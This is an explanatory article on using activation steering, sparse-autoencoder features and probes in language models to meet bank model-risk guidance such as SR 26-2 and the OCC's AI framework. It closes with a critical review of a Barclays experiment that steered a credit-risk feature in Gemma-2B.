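# Steering a model's internal activations as a compliance tool in finance, healthcare and insurance

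## How activation steering works and what regulators ask of a model

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes as it processes text. The trained model itself doesn't change, so removing the edit restores the original behaviour. The technique grew out of research into how language models work internally. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early general recipe for it.

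Banks, hospitals and insurers have begun to use language models to answer customers' questions and draft clinical notes. Their regulators expect them to test their models, explain decisions about individual people and track changes. Tatsat and Shater (2025), two analysts at Barclays, argued in *Beyond the Black Box* that tools for reading and editing a model's internals could help financial firms meet these expectations, though they added that few financial systems use such tools yet.

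### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector. Each vector then passes through a series of layers, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each layer does arithmetic on the vector using weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one user to the next. The results, called activations, depend on the text, so different loan applications produce different activations from the same weights.

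*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers pass along their results through a running vector called the residual stream. This vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the token's original vector, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores for each possible next token.

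Because layers pass information on by adding vectors to the residual stream, an engineer can intervene by adding another one. This takes a few lines of code attached to one layer, and the later layers process the sum like any other input.

### Making a steering vector

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that should pass borderline mortgage questions to a human adviser, and it answers too many of them itself. An engineer collects one set of prompts on which the assistant refers the customer and another on which it answers. She runs both sets, saves the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v. While the assistant is in use, her code changes each activation h at that layer to

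h' = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes towards referral, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model alone. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out the same formula and notes that engineers usually pick the layer by trying candidates on examples they have held back for the purpose.

In a simplified two-dimensional example, the average activation is (3, 2) for the "refer" prompts and (1, 1) for the "answer" prompts, so v = (2, 1). The later layers add the two numbers in an activation, and the assistant refers the customer if the total exceeds 4. A new customer's question produces h = (1.5, 1.5). The decision margin is 1.5 + 1.5 − 4 = −1, so the assistant answers the question itself. With α = 0.5, the activation becomes (2.5, 2), the margin rises to +0.5, and the assistant refers the customer. Each unit of α adds 3 to the margin, so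 any α above one third changes the decision in this case. A question that starts with a margin of −2 reaches only −0.5 with α = 0.5, so the assistant still answers it.

The second number also rose, from 1.5 to 2. If another part of the model uses that number to set how formal an answer sounds, the assistant's tone will shift along with its referrals, which is an off-target effect. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists such side effects among the open problems of steering, because models often store several concepts in overlapping directions. The paper also notes that steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues think the hypothesis holds well enough, often enough, to be useful, but warn that it may fail for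 some concepts, layers or models. The later layers of a real model are also more complex than a simple sum, so the flipping point has to be measured rather than calculated from the formula.

Steering coefficients are not on a common scale across models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the average length of the activation vector at the layers it steered and found about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. The experiments scaled steering vectors to length one and used coefficients of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 is therefore a strong push in the Llama model but less than one percent of the activation's length in the Qwen model. A reviewer can't judge how strong the steering was from a compliance file that gives the coefficient but omits the model, the layer and the scaling.

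### Removing a direction

Ablation takes a direction out of the activations. With u as the steering vector shrunk to length one, the formula is

h' = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u measures how much of the direction the activation contains, and the subtraction removes that amount. For the mortgage question, this removes (1.8, 0.9) and leaves (−0.3, 0.6), which has a margin of −3.7, lower than the average "answer" prompt's margin of −2. The activations in both groups of prompts contain a good deal of the direction, so removing all of it puts the activation outside the range of either group.

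In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried plain ablation of race and gender directions in models that screened job applicants, and Google's Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. They suspected that those models' unusually large activations were the cause. They instead used affine editing, which moves the activation to the midpoint between the two groups rather than to zero. In the mortgage example, this gives an activation of (1.9, 1.7) and a margin of −0.4.

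Karvonen and Marks's experiment also shows why a firm might edit a model's activations even though writing an instruction is much easier. Prompts against bias worked in simple tests, but once the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between otherwise matched candidates, in favour of Black and female applicants. Affine editing reduced the differences in the four open-weight models to typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by amounts ranging from 0.1 percentage points in one model to 3.7 in another, so a firm would have to measure the loss on its own model.

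### Features and probes

A difference of averages requires the engineer to know beforehand what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidates. Models represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them, so a single activation usually plays a part in several unrelated ones. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them at zero for any given text:

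f = ReLU(W_enc h + b), and then ĥ = W_dec f

The first step computes the features (ReLU replaces negative values with zero), and the second rebuilds an approximation, ĥ, of the original activation. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and large numbers of active features. Tatsat and Shater used an SAE with 16,384 features for Google's small Gemma-2B model. Another language model typically generates a feature's label, such as "credit risk", by describing what the passages where the feature is most active have in common.

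Each feature has its own direction in the activations, which can serve as a steering vector. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) holds the feature at a chosen value. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) instead multiplies the direction by a coefficient and by the feature's highest value in training, then adds the product to the residual stream. The paper notes that engineers can store this product, so the SAE doesn't have to run during use.

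*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with a slider that scales a feature from zero to double its value. In one example, a medical image model misclassified a melanoma because someone had overlaid the word "regular" on the picture. The feature that most influenced the wrong answer responded to text, and turning it off restored the right diagnosis.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations without changing them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the usual form of its score as the dot product of the activation with a direction that represents the concept. The rule in the mortgage example, which adds the two numbers and compares the total with 4, is a probe of this kind. A bank could use one to flag conversations for review without changing any answers. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but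 only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested this by ablating the directions its probes had found and, for comparison, the same number of random directions.

### Steering beside prompting, fine-tuning and filters

Firms already have three common ways to control a language model. They can write instructions into the prompt, fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, or put a filter between the model and the user. Ostermann and colleagues picture the model's behaviour as a path across a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point and steering deflects the path. Prompting and steering overlap, however, because a prompt also works by changing activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of steering whose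 strength varies from token to token.

| Method | What it alters | What a firm can record | How to reverse it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model receives | The exact wording and its version | Restore the earlier wording | Anyone who can write the model's instructions |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Training data, settings, test results, the new weights | Reinstall a saved copy of the old weights | The holder of the weights, or a customer whose vendor offers tuning |
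| Output filter | The finished answer, before the user sees it | The rule, its version, each blocked answer | Switch the rule off | The vendor or the firm running the application |
| Activation steering | Activations at chosen layers | Vector, layer, token positions, coefficient, model version | Set the coefficient to zero | The vendor, or the user of an open-weight model |

The last column shows the main practical obstacle for steering. A bank that uses a model only through a vendor's interface can write prompts and buy filters, but it cannot normally edit activations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that act while a model runs, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer output filtering.

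The third column lists what a firm can record, but very little of it is recorded by default. According to *Beyond Training*, the usage data that Anthropic returns with each request consists of token counts. An auditor could not tell from these counts that a steering vector was active.

### Four demands on a model

The rules differ between banking, healthcare and insurance, and between countries. Four demands recur.

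Validation means checking whether a model works as intended and where it fails. For example, before a bank relies on a new model that predicts which mortgage borrowers will default, staff who are independent enough from its developers check whether its design and assumptions make sense, which bank supervisors call conceptual soundness. They also run the model on loans from past years and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did, which is called outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) includes both ideas but excludes generative AI from its scope.

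Explanations concern individual decisions. Someone refused a car loan wants to know whether the cause was their income, their existing debts or a mistake in their file, and a US lender must give them specific reasons in an adverse action notice. Letting a language model write those reasons would be easy but risky, because it may leave out a factor that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decision flipped when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

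Change control is the set of rules for deciding, testing, approving and recording changes to a system in use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the need with an invented hospital assistant that drafts visit notes. Some months after launch, the patient safety office notices a cluster of cases with late follow-up on abnormal test results, many of which involved the assistant. The office needs to know which version was running during those visits, which settings it used and who approved them. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations this information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads.

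Monitoring continues the checks after launch. An insurer's model for estimating car repair costs can become inaccurate without being changed, because the price of parts rises. The insurer finds this out by comparing each month's estimates with the bills it paid. A vendor's model may also change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that from 8 October 2026 the name gemini-3.7-flash returned a different model from the one audited under that name, with nothing in the response to show it. Such a change can considerably alter audit results. On one measure in the same audit, based on the sums invested in funded founders, the gap was 30,435 euros for one DeepSeek model and 9,403 euros for its successor.

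### The appeal of a small, reversible edit

Steering has clear advantages under these demands. The edit is a single vector of at most some tens of thousands of numbers, whereas full fine-tuning can alter billions of weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering also usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little compute to run. A vector that small fits easily into a change-control file. Ojewale and colleagues already want firms to version their prompts and safety policies, with a named person responsible for every change, and firms could track steering vectors the same way.

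The edit can also be described in words, such as "reduce the influence of the gender direction." A validator can challenge that description, which is hard to do with a billion altered weights. Its accuracy has to be tested, however, and people can get a good result from an edit without understanding it. Labarta and colleagues gave eight machine learning practitioners two faulty image models to repair. All eight corrected both faults by steering, including some who had not identified the fault or the feature responsible. That result is awkward for validators because assessing conceptual soundness requires knowing why a fix works.

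Because the steering strength, α, is adjustable, the same model can serve as its own control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) generated answers with α at zero and at other values, always taking the most probable next token so that any difference in the output came from the steering alone. A validator could run the same comparison on a few thousand old loan files and record the value of α at which each decision changes.

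An engineer can turn steering off by changing one setting, which restores the original model within a minute and requires no retraining. Because steering is so easy to change, it also requires more record-keeping. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that one model version can behave differently on two dates if someone has changed the steering in between, so an audit has to identify the configuration and the time as well as the model. Switching a vector off also doesn't reverse decisions already made, such as a bank's rejection of an applicant, and the bank can find the affected applicants only if it logged when each setting ran.

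## United States bank guidance on model risk, and where a steered language model falls

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the guidance on models that bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. Model validators took much of their vocabulary from it, including "conceptual soundness" and "outcomes analysis". According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people thought the guidance was too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

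On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and looser text, SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank therefore faces no criticism merely for keeping no list of its models, but it could face action if it mispriced thousands of loans because nobody had checked its model.

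The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks that use many models or complex ones, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. The consulting firm CRA (2026) gives the example of a bank that relies heavily on vendors' models to detect money laundering, price deposits or decide on credit.

### What counts as a model, and how much it matters

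Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. A regression that uses an applicant's debts, income and payment history to estimate a 3% chance of default is therefore a model, while a spreadsheet that adds up the applicant's monthly debts is not. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes this definition as narrower than the 2011 definition.

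How closely a bank should examine a model depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business depends on the model's output, and the bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks ranks above one that doesn't. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for growth in its use. The agencies treat complexity, weak data and the number of assumptions separately, as the model's inherent risk.

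Materiality depends on use, so the size of a steering edit is a poor measure of it. A small coefficient in a model that scores $5 billion of mortgages may matter far more than a large one that makes marketing emails friendlier. The agencies also ask banks to consider risk across models that depend on one another. If a bank's complaint sorter, call summariser and mortgage assistant all run on one copy of a language model, a vector added to that copy to steer the mortgage assistant will also alter the other two.

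SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The 2011 text tied it to "incentives, competence, and influence" (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Reviewers now need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to have an effect. For steering, expertise would probably be the hardest of these to find. A validator who has spent a career on credit scorecards would have to judge whether the engineer chose a sensible layer, whether the example prompts resemble real customers' questions, and whether a random vector of the same length would have worked as well.

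### Validation under SR 26-2

A validator checks conceptual soundness by assessing and documenting the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and its developers' judgements. In a regression where higher debts raise the chance of default, the validator can question the economic theory behind that relationship. Many machine learning models have no such theory, and for these the agencies suggest that other assessments may be more practical, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

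This is the closest SR 26-2 comes to the tools used in steering. The agencies don't define interpretability measures. In banking the term usually refers to scores that show how much each input, such as income, contributed to a prediction, but it would also fit a probe's readings or the results of an ablation. It would not fit a steering vector in live use, because a measure leaves the model as it was. A validator who temporarily removes a "debt" feature to see whether the estimated risk of default falls is taking a measurement, but leaving the feature out when the bank scores real applicants changes how the model treats them. The code may be identical in both cases, so the bank's records have to show which it was doing.

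Suppose outcomes analysis shows that 3% of a year's borrowers defaulted when the model predicted 2%. The bank checks whether the gap exceeds its own threshold and, if so, considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The mortgage assistant from the previous section is harder to check, because nobody automatically finds out whether a customer needed a human adviser. The bank would have to review samples of conversations both with and without the vector, including those in which the assistant answered the question itself.

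Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The agencies allow exceptions for urgent business needs, and describe it as sound practice in those cases to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception could matter a good deal for steering, because an engineer can build and install a vector the same afternoon a fault is found, well before anyone has tested it for off-target effects. A bank could run the vector under restrictions for a few weeks while its validators test it, but it would need a firm date for finishing validation, since an emergency fix that seems to be working is easy to forget.

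A model may need an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment if monitoring shows that changes in products, customers or markets have made it less accurate. How often the bank revalidates a model depends partly on how often and how extensively the bank changes it.

The agencies ask for relatively little record-keeping. They call a comprehensive inventory of models "common industry practice" and say that an effective one holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. They add that adequate documentation helps a bank keep operations going, track recommendations and exceptions, and repair faulty models, but they do not list the items to record. If a bank recorded only the language model's name and version, an examiner could object that nobody can understand the risks of a steered model from an entry that omits the vector. That argument would be stronger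 than any claim by the bank that the name and version are enough.

### Footnote 3 and generative AI

In a footnote to the definition of a model, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." Generative AI produces content such as text, and agentic AI takes actions such as starting a payment. The guidance still covers other AI models and traditional statistical ones. The mortgage assistant therefore falls outside SR 26-2 whether or not an engineer steers it. Most of the models people steer also fall outside it, so the remark about interpretability measures doesn't apply to them.

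The boundary is less clear when a bank uses a language model to produce a number. Suppose the model reads a loan officer's notes and the bank takes the probability it assigns to the word "default" as an estimate of risk, without having it generate any text. The system could be out of scope because the footnote excludes generative models as a type, or in scope because the definition depends on what a method does, and this one produces a quantitative estimate, as a credit-scoring model does.

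A probe that uses regression to estimate a probability of default from a language model's activations is an ordinary statistical model, not a generative one. It appears to be in scope even if the language model that supplies its inputs is not. The validator would then have to judge the quality of inputs from a system outside the guidance. A bank that uses steering or a probe for credit decisions would be wise to treat the method as covered, since the decisions are just as material whether or not the guidance applies.

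SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but the agencies write in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Laws on lending, privacy and consumer protection apply regardless of the technology. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks still have to confront the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a June 2026 Reuters report that supervisors had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations.

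The agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. The exclusion has met political opposition from state attorneys general, who have urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

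### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework its examiners may use when they look at a bank's AI. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order that renamed everything federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary chatbots. In a footnote, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because its April guidance covers the rest.

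The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, such as data governance, testing and vendor risk, into six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to the mortgage assistant and is not part of the OCC's text.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | What a bank could show for a steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | A written statement of the behaviour the vector should change |
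| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | The number and kind of decisions that the vector alters |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A list of the people who can change the coefficient |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | A named owner, with regular checks for off-target effects |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures, contains them and recovers | A tested way to carry on with the vector switched off |
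| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Logs that tie each answer to the setting in force |

A bank can switch off a steering vector quickly, but that may not make the system resilient, because the bank presumably added the vector to correct something the original model did wrong. If the unsteered assistant answers questions it should refer, the bank needs another fallback, such as sending every mortgage question to an adviser until the engineers fix the problem.

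The OCC's position is that some established principles of model risk management may be instructive for AI, but a bank may adapt how widely, how often and how independently it applies them, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The bank may consider the consequences of a failure, how quickly the system changes, whether the same input can produce different outputs, and how far it relies on vendors or continuously updated models.

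Before deploying a system, and again after a material change, a bank may reassess the system's risk and document what it is for, what it is not for, who can invoke it, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. The bank would have to decide whether a new steering vector, or a higher coefficient on an existing one, counts as a material change. An engineer who thinks of the coefficient as a setting may not raise the question.

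The factors a bank may weigh when it classifies the risk of a use include explainability, reversibility, the consequences of a decision, its effect on customers and the system's autonomy. A bank could offer results from probes or ablations as evidence that it understands its model, but it would first have to show that those results are reliable. Reversibility most naturally refers to the decision rather than the software, so being able to remove a steering vector helps a bank little if it can't as easily undo a refused mortgage.

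The range, rigour and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. The OCC says explicitly that technical sophistication should not settle this, since a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that principle, a steering vector made from forty prompts could need as much testing as a costly fine-tuning run if both affect the same loans.

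The framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, and its provisions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But Morrison Foerster advises that it gives insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank would be imprudent to ignore a published list of likely questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

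### A new model, a change, an overlay or a control?

SR 26-2 doesn't mention steering, so a bank that wants to follow its principles has to decide how the agencies' general terms apply to a steering vector. The bank could classify the vector in four ways, which require different amounts of work.

**A new model.** A steering vector is hard to describe as a model in its own right. It is a fixed list of numbers that takes in no customer data and estimates nothing, and adding it to the activations is simple arithmetic, which the guidance's definition of a model excludes. Engineers use statistics to make the vector, but a regression coefficient is also made with statistics, and banks don't list each coefficient in their inventory as a separate model. Some systems also use a probe to decide when to steer, or a sparse autoencoder to compute features from each input. These components process data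 and produce numerical estimates, so they fit the definition much better and would need their own validation.

**A change to the model.** The case for this answer rests on what the edit does to the calculation. A layer receives the residual stream x and adds its own result, f(x), so the next layer receives x + f(x). With steering, the next layer receives

x + f(x) + αv

An engineer could get the same sum by adding αv to the layer's bias, a constant the layer adds to its result for every input, and saving the new bias with the model's weights. Apart from rounding, the two versions would answer every question identically. A bank that classified models by where the numbers are stored would call one version an altered model and the other an unaltered model with a setting. The two versions match only if the vector and coefficient stay constant and apply to every token. A vector that switches on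 only for some conversations can't be stored as a constant, but it gives validators more to test.

The closest wording in the guidance, which covers vendor models that a bank customises, supports this. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say it is sound practice to document, justify and evaluate the bank's adjustments as part of validation.

Engineers may try dozens of coefficients in a week, and fully validating each one would remove the main advantage of steering. The bank can instead measure how many decisions each new coefficient changes and use the result to set the level of review. Suppose it replays 1,000 logged mortgage questions through the simplified assistant from the previous section. A coefficient of 0.5 raises every decision margin by 1.5, so each question with a margin between −1.5 and 0 switches from an answer to a referral. If 120 questions lie in that range, 12% of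 decisions change. A bank might require full revalidation above 1% and a shorter review below it, with a stricter limit for decisions that could harm a customer.

Bankers normally use the word **overlay** for an adjustment to a model's output. A model might estimate $40 million of loan losses, and managers add $5 million because a flood has hit one region. The file then shows the original estimate, the addition and the reason for it. Steering acts before there is any output, so the original estimate never appears. The bank could recover it by running each case twice, once with the steering coefficient at zero, and recording the difference, but that roughly doubles the computation. In a real model, the difference would also vary between applicants because the later layers do not respond uniformly to the vector, so the bank could not justify the adjustment as a single amount.

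The steering vector in the mortgage assistant is meant to ensure that customers with difficult questions reach a human, so it seems to be a control in the OCC's sense. But the vector only makes referral more likely and still misses some questions, whereas a fixed rule can refer every question that contains the word "foreclosure". A bank that relies on steering as a control would need to know how often it fails, and would probably want a fixed rule or a human check as a backup.

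| Classification | When it fits | What the bank would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A probe or sparse autoencoder runs with the vector | Add it to the inventory, state its purpose, validate it and monitor it separately |
| Change to a model | The vector alters live outputs | Compare decisions before and after, review in proportion to the difference, record vector, layer, coefficient and approval |
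| Overlay | The bank also keeps the unsteered output for each case | Run each case twice, log the difference and justify it from outcomes |
| Control | The purpose is to prevent a particular failure | Measure how often the failure still occurs, keep testing and provide a backstop |

The second answer is the most convincing for an ordinary steering vector. Calling the vector a control describes why the bank made the change, but doesn't excuse the bank from validating it. This matters in practice because banks often approve safety measures faster than changes to a credit model, so a team in a hurry will be tempted to register a vector as a safety measure.

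### The United Kingdom and Canada

The classification would matter more in countries without an exclusion like footnote 3. CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a system that produces text can still count as a model. The statement discusses overlays as adjustments to a model's output, which fits steering no better than the American usage does.

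Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. If a large bank runs the same steered assistant in New York, London and Toronto, model risk guidance could therefore cover the assistant in London and Toronto from then, but not in New York.

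## The Barclays experiment: steering a credit-risk feature

In May 2025 Tatsat and Shater, the two Barclays analysts, published an experiment in which they steered a language model on a financial task. They had regulation in mind but did not match their results to particular rules. The views in the paper are their own, not the bank's. As far as they knew, nobody had applied this kind of research to finance before. But Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, of the US card company Discover Financial Services, had already traced which components of OpenAI's GPT-2 affect its answer when it is asked whether a customer's complaint describes illegal discrimination in lending (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, 2024).

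### The sentiment test

The Barclays analysts collected sentences that people had sorted into five classes, from very positive to very negative, by what each implied about a company's financial health or ability to keep repaying debt. They then had Gemma-2B sort the same sentences, first without steering and then with one SAE feature turned up.

The researchers chose feature 471. They had labelled the SAE's features by asking the model what the word "X" means while turning up one feature at a time on the "X". The model's definition therefore described what that feature had added. For feature 471, the definition began "The seriousness, credit, or financial risk associated with an entity".

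| Human label | Model's answer | Sentences, unsteered | Sentences, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Very positive (correct) | 654 | 953 |
| Very positive | Somewhat positive | 769 | 473 |
| Neutral | Somewhat positive | 132 | 36 |

When the model placed a very positive sentence in one of the two positive classes, it chose the right one 46% of the time before steering and 67% after. Tatsat and Shater report that accuracy improved in all five classes.

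### Smaller demonstrations

The analysts also used Neuronpedia, a website for exploring and steering the features of open-weight models, to steer a model's reading of a single sentence. The sentence described a company whose quarterly revenue had dropped sharply but which had secured long-term financing and reduced its debt. The model first rated the sentence 3, for mixed sentiment. When the analysts strongly turned up a different feature, labelled "concepts related to credit ratings and financial recovery", the rating rose to 4. They thought steering had drawn the model's attention to the financing and the lower debt. But the steered answer also cited a lower credit score, which the sentence didn't mention, and the rating alone wouldn't reveal that the model had made this up.

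In another experiment, the analysts tried to flag biased language in loan files. They wrote a few biased sentences about topics such as gender, marital status and ethnicity, and noted which features responded strongly. For each new text they calculated a bias ratio, the share of active features that came from this set, and flagged the text if the ratio passed a threshold.

| Loan text, in brief | Bias ratio | Result |
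|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.405 | Flagged |
| Men of this age repay more responsibly than women | 0.395 | Flagged |
| Denied because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.364 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score, approval recommended | 0.283 | Passed |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.250 | Passed |

Any threshold between 0.29 and 0.36 would separate the biased texts from the neutral ones, though Tatsat and Shater don't give theirs. Five texts are weak evidence, because random scores would rank the three biased ones highest one time in ten. The neutral texts also score surprisingly high. If a quarter of the features active on a remark about income and debt count as bias-related, the list of bias-related features probably includes many that respond to loan language in general.

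A better test would use pairs of texts that differ in one detail, such as "single mother with a steady income" and "applicant with a steady income". If the system flagged only the first, it would be detecting mentions of a group rather than bias against that group. No test of wording can detect discrimination that a lender doesn't put in writing.

The analysts also used SAE features from news headlines to train a decision tree, a simple classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. To catch unreliable answers, they measured how much of the total feature activation came from two finance features. If that share was below 20%, a threshold they chose for illustration, the system searched a database of financial documents before answering. They demonstrated this on one question, about deadlines for reporting major corporate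 events to the US securities regulator.

### The design of the sentiment test

A validator could not repeat Tatsat and Shater's sentiment test, because they give neither the layer nor the steering coefficient. The layer is needed because Google released SAEs for various layers of its Gemma models, and feature 471 in one is unrelated to feature 471 in another.

It is also unclear why the edit worked. It made the model rate good news more highly, which is surprising for a credit-risk feature. Perhaps the model began to rate news as a lender would, so that a successful refinancing became very good news. Or perhaps steering made it choose stronger words. This second explanation fits the definition of feature 471, which starts with "seriousness", and the fact that most of the extra correct answers came from replacing "somewhat" with "very". The reported gains in all five classes count against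 it, since simply choosing "very" more often should have made the two "somewhat" classes less accurate. A validator could test it by renaming the classes A to E, and by steering with random vectors of the same length.

The comparison also put the unsteered model at a disadvantage. The annotators considered each company's ability to repay its debts, but the prompt asked the model only to rate the sentence "as a sentiment", without mentioning debt or credit. Steering may simply have made up for the missing instruction. The analysts suggest that steering could replace prompts such as "Analyze from a credit risk perspective", but they never tested that prompt.

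Four months earlier, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had compared prompting with steering on two Gemma models, using SAEs from the same collection. The models had to work a given concept into their answers, which another language model graded for the concept, relevance and fluency. Prompting beat every steering method, and SAE features did poorly. *Steering LLMs?* later got much better results from SAEs by using labelled data to choose the features and by fitting a separate coefficient to each one, but prompting stayed ahead. That paper calls feature steering "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production. These results are a good reason to try a prompt first, though they don't prove that prompting would have worked better at Barclays, because writing about a topic is a different task from sorting sentences.

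A bank with well over a thousand labelled sentences could also train an ordinary classifier on them. The analysts did this for share prices and note that a similar approach could work for sentiment, but they don't compare it with steering.

### Test data and outcomes

Tatsat and Shater don't mention setting any sentences aside for a final test. If they tried several features or coefficients on these sentences and kept the best, the gain they report is probably too high. Chance alone can't explain a gain of 21 percentage points, since the standard error on the unsteered 46% is about 1.3 points. The greater risk is that the chosen setting suits this collection, perhaps because it contains so many very positive sentences, and would do worse on next year's news. Wu and colleagues chose each coefficient on half of their instructions and scored it on the other half. A bank could do the same, then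 test the result on sentences from another source or period.

Human labels are also a poor substitute for outcomes. A validator doing outcomes analysis would want to compare the ratings with later events, such as credit downgrades or missed payments. Agreement with annotators is useful evidence, but annotators can make the same mistake, and the analysts don't report how many people labelled each sentence or how often those people agreed with each other.

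### Choosing the coefficient and finding side effects

"How much should we steer?" is a question that Tatsat and Shater raise themselves and leave open. A month later, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, proposed a rule. An engineer finds a coefficient that works well on one model and scales it for another by the average size of their active features on ordinary text:

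α = α_ref × (z / z_ref)

Here z is the new model's average, and α_ref and z_ref are the reference model's coefficient and average. The reference model, GPT-2, had a coefficient of 5 and an average of 1.792. For Gemma-2 2B, the rule gave a coefficient of 17.6, which implies an average of about 6.3. A search through many values found that 30 worked best, raising a score for closeness to the target topic by 0.207, compared with 0.206 for 17.6. On legal text, a coefficient of 100 lowered the score below that of the unsteered model.

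A bank could use the rule only as a starting point for feature 471, because Joshi and colleagues raised many features at once and measured whether the output was on topic, not whether it was correct.

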